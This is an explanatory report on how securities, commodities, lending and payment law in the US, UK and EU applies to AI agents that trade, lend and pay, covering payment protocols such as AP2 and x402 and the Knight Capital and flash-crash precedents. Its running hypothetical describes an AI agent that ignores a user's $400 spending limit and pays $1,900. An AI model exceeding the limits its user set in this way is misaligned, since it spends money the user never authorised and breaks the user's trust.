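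Foster's requirement would have helped the defrauded fan if someone had been required to enforce it. Banks and exchanges could enforce it because they already identify their customers. Stablecoin issuers mostly could not under the June proposal, because an AI agent that earns its tokens from other wallets never becomes their customer. Congress could require enforcement by the companies that rent out computing power, which every AI agent needs, but those companies have no general duty to ask what their customers' software does with its money.

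## Investing, trading and lending by AI agents

The ticket buyer can see at once that $1,900 is more than $400, but a bad investment is harder to recognize. An AI agent could put a retiree's savings into a single technology stock at the market price and within every limit the user set, and the loss might not come until a year later. Payment law deals mainly with whether the user agreed to a payment, while investment law also covers whether the choice suited the user and whether the person who made it had a conflict of interest. Lending law also has to protect the borrower.

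On May 27, Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage, announced that customers could connect AI agents from other companies to its trading platform. An agent can trade only with the money in a separate account that the customer opens. At first, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood planned to add options, cryptocurrency, futures and event contracts (bets on whether something will happen). Robinhood states in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the AI agents and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. Yet it promises in the same announcement that support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did.

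### Investment advisers in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as a person in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or about buying or selling them. An AI agent is not a person, so the adviser would have to be its provider. Large advisers register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most small ones register with a state.

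A monthly subscription can count as compensation for investment advice. A provider of a general-purpose AI agent might argue that customers pay it for software, and that it is no more an adviser than a spreadsheet maker is. This argument is fairly strong if the user writes the strategy and the agent only carries it out, but much weaker if the provider advertises that the agent picks good investments.

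The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications of general and regular circulation from its definition of an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let Christopher Lowe keep selling investment newsletters even though the SEC had revoked his company's registration after his criminal convictions. The newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, without tailoring it to anyone's personal situation. A market report that an AI system writes for all subscribers every Monday might qualify for the exclusion, but an AI agent that reads a user's holdings and recommends selling some of them almost certainly would not.

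An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty. The SEC explained in 2019 that this includes giving advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives, and disclosing conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to consent to them. The client and adviser can agree to limit the services, but the client cannot waive the duty. A provider that counts as an adviser owes its user loyalty under a federal statute, whereas it is disputed whether agency law imposes that duty on a shopping assistant's provider.

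SEC staff applied these duties to automated advisers in February 2017. These services, often called robo-advisers, typically give clients a questionnaire and then use an algorithm to choose a portfolio. The staff suggested that firms explain what the algorithm does, what it assumes and when a human might override it. They also wanted questionnaires to gather enough information for suitable advice and to catch contradictory answers. Finally, they suggested that firms test their code before and after launch and supervise any outside developer.

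An AI agent's provider could easily follow the 2017 guidance's advice on disclosure. But the agent may learn about a user from months of conversation instead of a questionnaire, and a passing remark about early retirement could change the portfolio. Testing is also harder because the same model may give different answers to the same question. The guidance states the staff's views and is not binding, so it leaves open how much variation is acceptable.

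### Brokers and the gap between two companies

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a broker is a person in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others. Courts and the SEC consider whether the person takes a commission on each trade, solicits investors, negotiates prices or handles customers' money. An AI agent's provider can reasonably argue that it is not a broker if it charges a flat fee and sends orders to a licensed brokerage. A provider that earns $1 per trade has a weaker case, because it profits when its agent trades more often than the user needs.

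Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a licensed brokerage must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. This duty does not apply when the brokerage only carries out the customer's order, because it has made no recommendation. A brokerage that accepts orders from a customer's AI agent will say that it recommended nothing, and the agent's provider will say that it only sells software. If both are right, nobody owes the customer a duty to choose investments carefully.

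Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC on June 23 to ask whether using an outside AI agent reduces a brokerage's obligations, and when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They requested answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reported finding no public reply by August 13.

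In a speech published in May, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) called it a mistake to think that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". FINRA (2026), the industry body that supervises American brokerages, reminded its members that its rules still apply when they use AI. Both statements clearly cover a brokerage's own software, but a brokerage could argue that it has not deployed or used an AI agent that a customer brought.

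Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, has asked whether an AI agent's output would count as investment advice or marketing, and whether an AI system might itself have to register, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* (2025). Providers most need the SEC to answer the first question.

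In 2023 the SEC proposed special rules for technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior. Brokerages and advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in that technology instead of merely disclosing them. Critics objected that the proposal defined technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with a 2022 proposal that would have made advisers vet and monitor outside companies that perform important functions for them. *Investment Adviser Compliance* (2026) describes the withdrawals as a break from several years of increasingly detailed regulation. Foster and Sherman want the SEC to revisit the 2023 proposal's concerns.

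### Pooled money and the Howey test

Different rules apply if a provider collects money from many users and lets one AI agent invest all of it. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a Florida company sold strips of an orange grove together with a contract to tend the trees and share the profits. The Supreme Court held that this arrangement was an investment contract, and therefore a security, because the buyers invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from the efforts of others.

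Suppose 500 users each pay $10,000 into a $5 million pool. They have invested money in a common enterprise and expect a profit. A court would probably count the work of the provider's staff as the efforts of others, even if the provider argued that the profits come from software, because the staff choose the model, write its instructions and keep it running.

The provider would have a better argument if it launched the AI agent and then gave up all control. Appeals courts disagree about whether a promoter's work before the sale counts. In *SEC v. Life Partners* (1996), investors bought shares in the life insurance policies of terminally ill people, and the court held that the promoter's earlier selection of the policies was not enough. Another court counted such work in a similar case, *SEC v. Mutual Benefits* (2005). Unlike a life insurance policy, an AI agent is built to keep making investment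 decisions, so its developer's earlier work may matter more.

If the users' shares in the pool are securities, the provider must register the offering with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. A pool that mainly invests in securities is usually also an investment company, like a mutual fund. The usual exemptions for private funds allow either at most 100 investors or only very wealthy ones, so they would not cover this pool.

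If the provider kept each user's $10,000 in a separate account, it could avoid the fund rules but would still be an adviser. To qualify for an SEC safe harbor, it would have to manage each account according to that user's situation and let the user impose reasonable restrictions.

The same questions arise for "crypto vaults", programs that pool users' cryptocurrency and invest it to earn a return. Atkins wants the SEC to clarify how securities and adviser law applies to them.

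### Futures and event contracts

When an AI agent moves from shares to futures, swaps or most event contracts, the regulator becomes the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The Commodity Exchange Act defines a commodity trading advisor as a person who, for compensation or profit, is in the business of advising others about trading these products. The definition expressly includes advice given through electronic media.

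Publishers have an exemption here too. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal judge held that the CFTC could not constitutionally require the publishers of impersonal newsletters and trading software to register. The CFTC then exempted advisors who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to particular clients. An AI agent that trades event contracts for a user directs that user's account and usually tailors its advice to the user. Its provider could rely on another exemption if it advised no more than 15 people in 12 months and did not present itself to the public as a trading advisor, but few commercial products have so few users.

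A company that collects money from others to trade these products together is a commodity pool operator. It generally has to register, give investors a disclosure document and report to them regularly. Pools are exempt if they have no more than 15 participants and no more than $400,000 in contributions. The 500-user pool has too many participants to qualify, but fifteen friends who each gave $10,000 to one member's AI agent would have a pool of $150,000 and could fit within both limits.

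The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has been more willing than Atkins to consider new rules. Corso (2026), in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, reports that on May 12 he raised the possibility of such rules for exchanges and other regulated companies. He was already meeting firms that wanted to put AI models into trading advisory software, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The CFTC then scheduled a public panel for October 28 to discuss whether and how its rules apply when AI agents trade for others (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026).

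### Advice and management in Europe and Britain

The European Union's directive on investment services, MiFID II, separates investment advice from portfolio management. Investment advice is a personal recommendation to a client about one or more transactions in financial instruments, such as shares or funds. Portfolio management means managing an individual client's investments with discretion, under a mandate from that client. An AI agent that proposes buying a fund and waits for approval is giving advice. If its provider switches on automatic trading, the service becomes portfolio management.

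Both services require authorization. The firm must also learn about the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and ability to bear losses, and choose something suitable. Under a supplementary regulation, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment. The European rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than the American ones, since a portfolio manager generally may not keep a commission from a fund company even if the client knows about it.

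In a May 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, told investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers tools such as ChatGPT that staff might use on their own initiative. In March 2025 the authority warned consumers that public AI tools are unlikely to be authorized and have no duty to act in an investor's best interest. Neither document covers a customer who connects an outside AI agent to a licensed brokerage.

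British law divides the same work into more categories. The Regulated Activities Order of 2001 lists the activities that require authorization when someone carries them on as a business.

| What the AI agent does | Activity under the British order |
|---|---|
| Recommends a particular fund | Advising on investments |
| Sends the user's approved order to a brokerage | Arranging deals in investments |
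| Buys and sells at its own discretion | Managing investments |

The definition of advising is wider for an unauthorized company than for most licensed firms. A licensed firm generally needs permission to advise only if it makes personal recommendations. An unauthorized AI company may need authorization to give any advice on the merits of a particular investment, even if it gives everyone the same advice. The order has an exclusion for publications.

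A chatbot can easily cross this line in conversation. Explaining what an index fund is does not count as advice on a particular investment, but answering a user who then asks which fund to buy might. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26 percent of British consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. Few of them realize they would have no formal route to redress. Only 9 percent of consumers use traditional advisers, so a strict reading of the definition could leave many people without any advice.

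### Borrowing, finding a loan and lending

An AI agent can borrow money for the user, introduce the user to lenders, or lend the user's money to someone else.

Robinhood's credit card for AI agents lets an agent borrow on the user's behalf. The user sets a spending limit on a separate virtual card and decides whether to approve each purchase. Each purchase is a loan from the bank that issues the card, on terms the user accepted when opening the account. A new loan is harder to delegate because the borrower has to receive and accept its terms.

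In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act requires a lender to disclose certain loan terms before the borrower becomes bound. If someone borrows $2,000 and repays $2,180 a year later, the lender must disclose the amount financed ($2,000), the finance charge ($180), the annual percentage rate (9 percent) and the total of payments ($2,180). For an electronic disclosure to replace a paper one, the borrower must have consented in a way that reasonably shows they can open it. If an AI agent opens the file and accepts the loan, that does not show that the borrower can open it. Still, the disclosure is meant to let borrowers compare loans, and an AI agent could compare 50 annual percentage rates more reliably than most people.

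A lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to give the specific reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires. The National Consumer Law Center explains that a lender can't simply tell the applicant that their score was too low or that they failed to meet internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

An AI agent that applies to many lenders can weaken this right. Suppose it applies to eight lenders for one user, seven refuse, and the user accepts the eighth lender's offer. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the seven lenders then don't have to explain their refusals to the user. If the user accepts no offer, every lender that refused must give its reasons, either directly or through the company that submitted the application. Even then, the AI agent might file the explanations without showing them to the user,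 unless the user has asked to see them.

A provider whose AI agent finds loans for users may be a loan broker, and many American states require loan brokers to have a license. If the provider regularly refers applicants to lenders, it must also obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination. It must give applicants a full explanation of a refusal only if it takes part in the credit decision. An AI agent that decides which applicants a lender sees comes close to taking part in that decision.

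British law applies to brokers earlier in the lending process. Credit broking includes introducing an individual to a lender, presenting a credit agreement and helping with the application, so a provider could need authorization even if it doesn't influence the lender's decision. Lenders have a strong reason to check that a broker is authorized, because they may be unable to enforce a loan that came through an unauthorized one.

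Under a revised European Union directive on consumer credit, applicants can ask for human intervention and an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. The directive's rules apply from November 20, 2026.

When an AI agent lends the user's money, the user may become a regulated lender without noticing. The Truth in Lending Act generally applies to a person who made more than 25 consumer loans in the previous calendar year, or who passes that number in the current one. A user who lends $2,000 to one borrower is not covered, but an AI agent might split the $2,000 into 26 loans of about $77 each to reduce the risk of default. The user would then have to give the required disclosures to every further borrower.

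States have different tests for when a lender needs a license. New York, for instance, requires a business to have one if it lends individuals $25,000 or less at more than 16 percent interest. An unlicensed lender that charges more than 16 percent may be unable to recover even the amount it lent.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, with no threshold of 26 loans. A user whose AI agent regularly makes such decisions would therefore have to explain its refusals. The agent can write a plausible reason in seconds, such as irregular income, but it is much harder to establish that this was why the model refused, and giving a false reason breaks the law. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders to be especially specific when an algorithm uses data from outside the application, but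 it has since rescinded that document too.

### One AI agent with $10,000

Suppose a provider advertises an AI agent that manages people's savings for $10 a month. A user has $10,000 and asks it to earn a good return without much risk. The AI agent leaves $4,000 in a savings account, puts $4,000 into a stock fund through a brokerage, and lends $2,000 to another user for a year at 9 percent.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
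|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $4,000 in savings | Banking law covers the deposit | Banking law covers the deposit, and advice on it needs no investment license | Same as in the United Kingdom |
| Puts $4,000 into a stock fund | The provider is probably an investment adviser | Managing investments | Portfolio management |
| Lends $2,000 to another user | State lending and loan broker laws, and possibly securities law | Running a lending platform or credit broking | Mostly national law if the borrower is a consumer |

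In the United States, the provider's duties probably begin before the AI agent buys anything. SEC staff have long treated advice on whether to hold securities or some other asset as investment advice. Deciding how to split money between the bank and the fund is advice of this kind, even though an ordinary savings account is not a security. Payment law governs the transfer from the bank to the brokerage.

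If the fund falls by 20 percent, the user loses $800. If the investment was suitable, the user bears the loss. If the user had told the AI agent that the money was for tuition due in three months, the provider has probably breached its duty of care. But the Supreme Court held in *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979) that clients cannot sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act. They can only cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, which here means the $10 monthly fees. To recover the $800, the user would need a claim under state law or the provider's contract, unless the SEC brought a case and returned money to clients. In Britain, the user could complain about an authorized provider to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

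The loan is the step with the least certain legal status. If the provider only introduced the two users, it was probably a loan broker. If it chose the borrower, collected the repayments and sold the user a note that pays out as the borrower repays, the note may be a security. The SEC treated notes sold by the lending website Prosper as securities in 2008, partly because lenders relied on Prosper to run the platform and collect the debts. British law has a separate category for companies that run lending platforms. The European Union's crowdfunding regulation covers loans to businesses but not to consumers, so the provider might need a different license in each country. Deposit insurance in the United States, Britain and the European Union does not cover the $2,000 if the borrower defaults.

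A month later, the AI agent sells $1,000 of the fund to make another loan, and the lending platform pays the provider $20 for the referral. Even if the loan is not a security, the fund is, so the provider has advised the user to sell a security while earning money from the sale. The Advisers Act requires it to disclose the payment and obtain the user's informed consent.

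## Whether payment protocols can prove what the user allowed

In most disputes over a payment by an AI agent, someone has to prove what the user allowed. The ticket buyer's $400 limit may exist only in a chat log that the provider keeps. Several companies have published payment protocols, which are shared technical rules for messages between an AI agent, a seller and a payment firm. Some turn the user's instruction into a signed mandate. The mandate can prove that the AI agent broke a $400 limit, but it proves much less if the instruction was to get good seats. The mandate also cannot change who bears the loss under a statute.

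### A purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, and released version 0.2, which lets an AI agent pay while the user is away.

Suppose a user wants an AI agent to buy two tickets for at most $400 while the user sleeps. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent first drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable tickets and sellers. The payment mandate sets the $400 maximum and can name the card and an expiry time. A separate program with no AI model in it, such as a phone wallet, shows both drafts to the user. The user approves them with a fingerprint, and the program signs them with the user's key. The mandates also identify the agent's own key, so other software can't use them.

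When the AI agent finds tickets, the seller sends it a signed record of the items and the price. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates, one for those exact tickets and one for the exact payment. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the seller's record, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.

The AI agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which compares the price with the $400 maximum. If the price is within that limit, the provider issues a payment token. The AI agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the seller, which checks that the user accepted these tickets. The seller's payment processor checks the payment mandates again before it takes the money. The seller and the processor then return signed receipts.

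| Record | Who signs it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate (acceptable tickets and sellers) | The user | The seller |
| Open payment mandate ($400 maximum) | The user | The credential provider, the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout mandate (these tickets) | The AI agent | The seller |
| Closed payment mandate (this payment) | The AI agent | The same firms as the open payment mandate |

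The user's bank may also receive the payment mandate, but AP2 does not require this. The process is simpler when the user is present at checkout, because they approve the final order and sign the closed mandates directly.

The seller normally does not see the $400 limit, which protects the user's privacy and stops the seller from raising a $310 price to $399. But it also makes it harder for the user to get out of the contract by showing that the seller should have known the order was a mistake. The user could argue that the payment processor's knowledge counts as the seller's, since the processor was working for the seller. No court appears to have considered that argument.

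### An x402 payment

x402, the protocol that Coinbase initiated, asks for much less. The buyer needs no signup or contract, according to Polygon, a blockchain network that supports it. If a ticket site accepted x402 and quoted $1,900, the AI agent would simply sign a stablecoin payment for that amount with the wallet's key. The site could then ask another company, called a facilitator, to check the signature and submit the payment to the blockchain. The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare explains, because it only passes on a transaction that the payer has already signed.

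That signature proves that someone with the key agreed to pay $1,900 to the seller's address. It does not show who the user is or that the user set a $400 limit.

An AI agent can use AP2 and x402 together for one purchase. In AP2's published sample code, the user signs mandates and the agent pays through x402. Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* describes AP2 as an authorization layer that does not move money. A user who combined the two would have a record of the limit but still no bank to ask for a refund.

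### Four other schemes

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Under ACP's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the user's payment details to the seller's payment processor, which returns a token that can be used once, up to a maximum amount. OpenAI passes the token to the seller, which remains the business legally making the sale. If the AI agent assembled a $1,900 order when the user had asked for less, the token could still allow $1,900, and it would not show what the user had asked for. OpenAI first used ACP for Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature, but Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly moved away from Instant Checkout.

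The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, resembles x402 but can also carry card payments. *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, appears to describe the exchange MPP relies on. Under the draft, a server can accept a payment as valid and still refuse access to what the buyer paid for. The receipt is optional, so a buyer who is refused access might have little evidence besides the payment itself.

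Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly deals with identity. The AI agent signs its messages to a shopping site so the site can tell it apart from an unknown bot. OpenAI asks sellers to recognize a similar method called Web Bot Auth, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). A seller that recognizes the agent still does not know what the user asked for.

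Mastercard has gone further with Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording the user's instruction. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says Mastercard developed it with Google. PYMNTS reported in April that the Alliance plans to use both Verifiable Intent and AP2 in writing a common specification.

| | AP2 | ACP | x402 | MPP | Visa and Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the user's instruction | Signed mandates | A token for one order | None | Usually none | Varies, with a signed record under Verifiable Intent |
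| Spending limit | Per payment or in total | A maximum on each token | Only if the wallet has one | Depends on the payment method | On the token or the card |
| How the user withdraws permission | Mostly by letting the mandate expire | The token works only once | By emptying the wallet or canceling the key | Depends on the payment method | Through the issuer or the wallet app |
| Identity | The AI agent's key | The AI platform | A wallet address | Depends on the payment method | An AI agent that the network recognizes |
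| Dispute rights | Those of the payment method | Usually those of the card | No card or bank process | Those of the payment method | Those of the card |
| Who holds the money before payment | The user's bank, card issuer or wallet | The user's bank or card issuer | The wallet | Depends on the payment method | The user's bank or card issuer |

Revocation is a weak point in AP2. The specification recommends the shortest practical expiry time, and its sample mandates last one hour. But a user who wants the AI agent to spend two weeks watching for returned tickets needs a two-week mandate. AP2 suggests that shopping software let users manage their active mandates, but it has no standard procedure for telling every credential provider and seller that a user has withdrawn one. In the United States, a debit card user who withdraws a mandate should notify the bank as well.

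### When a signed mandate proves the overspend

If everyone follows AP2, the $1,900 purchase fails because the credential provider has to compare the payment with the $400 maximum and refuse to issue a token. So a dispute should arise only if a company skipped its checks or the AI agent paid outside the protocol.

If the credential provider skipped its check, the user has very good evidence. The open mandate shows that the user agreed to $400, and the closed mandate shows that only the AI agent agreed to $1,900. The user could cite both records in a claim against the AI agent's provider, and perhaps against the credential provider.

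The evidence is weaker if the AI agent typed a stored card number into an ordinary checkout page. The user may have signed an open mandate, but nobody checked it and there is no closed mandate to compare with it. The user also has to find a copy of the open mandate. Under AP2, the AI agent is expected to store its mandates, but the rules on keeping and retrieving evidence are left to others, so the provider may hold the best evidence for a user's claim against it.

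AI agents make enough payments outside the protocols that banks have noticed. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with card numbers customers have given them, but that agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe completes some purchases by paying with a one-time virtual card. Merchants complain that the card networks classify it as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept.

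A mandate's value as evidence also depends on whose key signed it. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the user has a digital credential from a company that sellers and payment firms trust, and the credential's key signs the mandate. In the other, the provider shows the mandate in its own app and signs with its own key after the user approves. In the second arrangement, the signature proves only that the provider reported the user's approval, so Contentbase's claim that any party can verify that a real human signed is too strong. The signature is good evidence against the provider, which can hardly deny a limit it signed, but weaker evidence against the user, because the provider would benefit from showing that the user agreed to a higher amount.

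### When a valid signature proves little

The AI agent drafts the mandates, so it can misunderstand the user before anyone signs. For example, it might read "two tickets for at most $400" as $400 each and set the maximum at $800. If the user approves the draft without noticing and the agent spends $760, every signature is valid and the mandate suggests that the user agreed to pay up to $800.

Under AP2, the AI agent still infers the user's intent when it drafts the mandate, although the documentation describes the protocol's principle as "verifiable intent, not inferred action". The improvement is that the user sees the draft and can correct it. Courts usually hold people to terms they signed without reading, so a careless user could be worse off with a signed mandate than with a chat log of the original request.

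In the documentation's own concert example, the user wants two tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the $1,000 limit, but AP2 has no standard way to express "close to the main stage" because the checkout mandate identifies acceptable items by product code. The AI agent would have to decide which seats are close enough and list them for the user to approve.

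If it listed row 40 and then bought two seats there for $900, the signed mandate would prove that the user approved a list containing row 40, but not that the user knew how far row 40 was from the stage. A seller unsure whether it can meet the request can ask the user to return and confirm, which would prevent some of these disputes. Developers can also add new kinds of conditions to AP2, but a company must treat any condition it does not recognize as unmet.

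AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from misleading an AI agent, so they rely on ordinary software to enforce the limits.

### Whether the record satisfies the law on consent

AP2's documentation calls its records "non-repudiable", which in cryptography means that the holder of a key cannot plausibly deny having signed something. In court, a user can still argue that someone else had the phone, that the screen was misleading or that the provider signed without approval. Elsewhere, the documentation says only that the records give payment networks evidence for deciding who is accountable. Visa or Mastercard could write rules that give a signed mandate a particular effect in card disputes. Those rules would bind the banks and merchants that join the network, but they could not take away a user's statutory rights.

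A protocol is a private standard, so its records are evidence, but what must be proved still depends on the statute. Under American debit card law, even a perfect record of the $400 limit may not help the user against the bank, because the user furnished the card. With the same record, the user could win a case against the provider. The record is more useful in a credit card dispute, where it shows that the AI agent had no actual authority to spend $1,900. If the seller's processor saw the limit, the seller may find it harder to claim that the AI agent appeared to have authority.

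In Britain and the European Union, the record directly supports the argument that the user consented only to $400, but the bank would have to agree to accept signed mandates as a form of consent. Even then, strong customer authentication requires an exact amount and payee, which an open mandate does not contain. The closed mandate contains both, but the AI agent signs it. These rules fit well only when the user approves the final order, and then the AI agent is no longer paying on its own.

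No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a record made under any of these protocols proves consent. British regulators expect financial firms to check what a user has allowed. A signed mandate could help firms do this, but the regulators have not said that it would be enough.

### What private guarantees add

A card company can promise refunds that the law does not require. In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from mistakes by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express's *The next generation of commerce* describe this protection as a future benefit for credit cards it issues in the United States. It would cover the full purchase and other reasonable costs that the mistake directly caused.

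A user can claim from American Express only if the AI agent is registered with the company, uses its developer tools, and has sent it the user's "authenticated purchase intent". Musat describes this as a structured record, approved by the user, of what the AI agent may do. The purchase must depart from that record, and the user must start a return with the merchant before claiming, where possible. American Express will review the claim and may refuse it if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

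The ticket buyer would have a strong claim if the record contained the $400 limit. The resale site might refuse to take the tickets back, but the terms require the user to start a return only if one is possible. American Express could then cover the whole $1,900, not just the $1,500 over the limit. A user who had asked only for the best seats might receive nothing. A user whose AI agent failed to send the record would also receive nothing, even though the user could not control that failure.

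The guarantee would do little for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet as it works now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the AI agent to buy. A user who approved the $1,900 total would therefore have created a record that matched the purchase. The card's ordinary protections still apply, for instance if an item is defective. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that some ChatGPT Plus subscribers gained access in December, and mentions only the cards' existing benefits and protections.

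To prevent mistakes, American Express also presented a framework in October for checking a customer's purchase intent before an AI agent completes the payment, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). The company has a commercial reason to pay for some mistakes, since customers who trust the guarantee may use its cards more. But it reserves the right to change the guarantee's terms at any time, whereas it could not change a cardholder's rights under the Truth in Lending Act.

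## What algorithmic trading rules offer as a precedent

Regulators have already dealt with software that moves money faster than people can monitor. By 2010, computer programs accounted for most trading on American stock exchanges, and in 2012 one faulty program cost its owner more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Regulators put duties on the firms that send orders and the exchanges that accept them. They gave the programs no legal status, so nobody had to decide whether a program could consent to a trade or be at fault for it.

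### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The manager had set it to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. These trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

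The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

How much the fund's program contributed is still disputed. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with large orders he never meant to fill. But the program did what its user had asked. The user had not set a price limit, unlike in the ticket example, where the AI agent ignored one.

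After the crash, regulators and exchanges added automatic halts. Exchanges now pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 pauses the whole American stock market for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Trading paused market-wide four times in March 2020.

### The American Market Access Rule

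An ordinary investor cannot send orders directly to a stock exchange, because only brokers and other members have access. Before 2010, some brokers let high-speed traders send orders under the brokers' own identifiers without checking the orders first. The SEC proposed ending this practice a few months before the flash crash and did so in November 2010 with its release *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*.

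The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to check orders before they reach the exchange. The broker must reject any order that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that are outside sensible price or size limits or look like duplicates. The broker must control the financial checks itself. It may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. The broker must review the whole system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

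The rule covers orders from "a customer or any other person", so it applies whether a person or an AI agent wrote the order. Robinhood says it does not control the AI agents its customers connect, but whichever broker sends their orders to an exchange must still apply these limits. The limits protect brokers and the market. They do not test whether a trade suits the customer, so an order to put a retiree's whole account into one technology stock could pass every check.

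On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the order protection rule, which generally stops an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Comments were due by August 17 (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). The proposal would also amend the Market Access Rule (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation*, 2026). This amendment should have little effect on the limits, because the Market Access Rule mentions order protection only in an exception for firms that route orders between exchanges. The changes could come in early 2027 (Lyudvig, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, 2026).

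### Knight Capital

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its order router. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the incident in detail.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders that would start on August 1, 2012. It wrote new code for the router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again.

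The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

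Knight could have caught the mistake before trading began. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

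Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it, and it had no procedure for shutting the router down when it malfunctioned. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. The ticket buyer's $400 limit has the same weakness if it exists only in a chat with the AI agent. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened, and staff had to memorize the limits because the screen did not display them.

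Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of Knight's trading loss, and the loss had already given the firm a much stronger reason to improve its controls.

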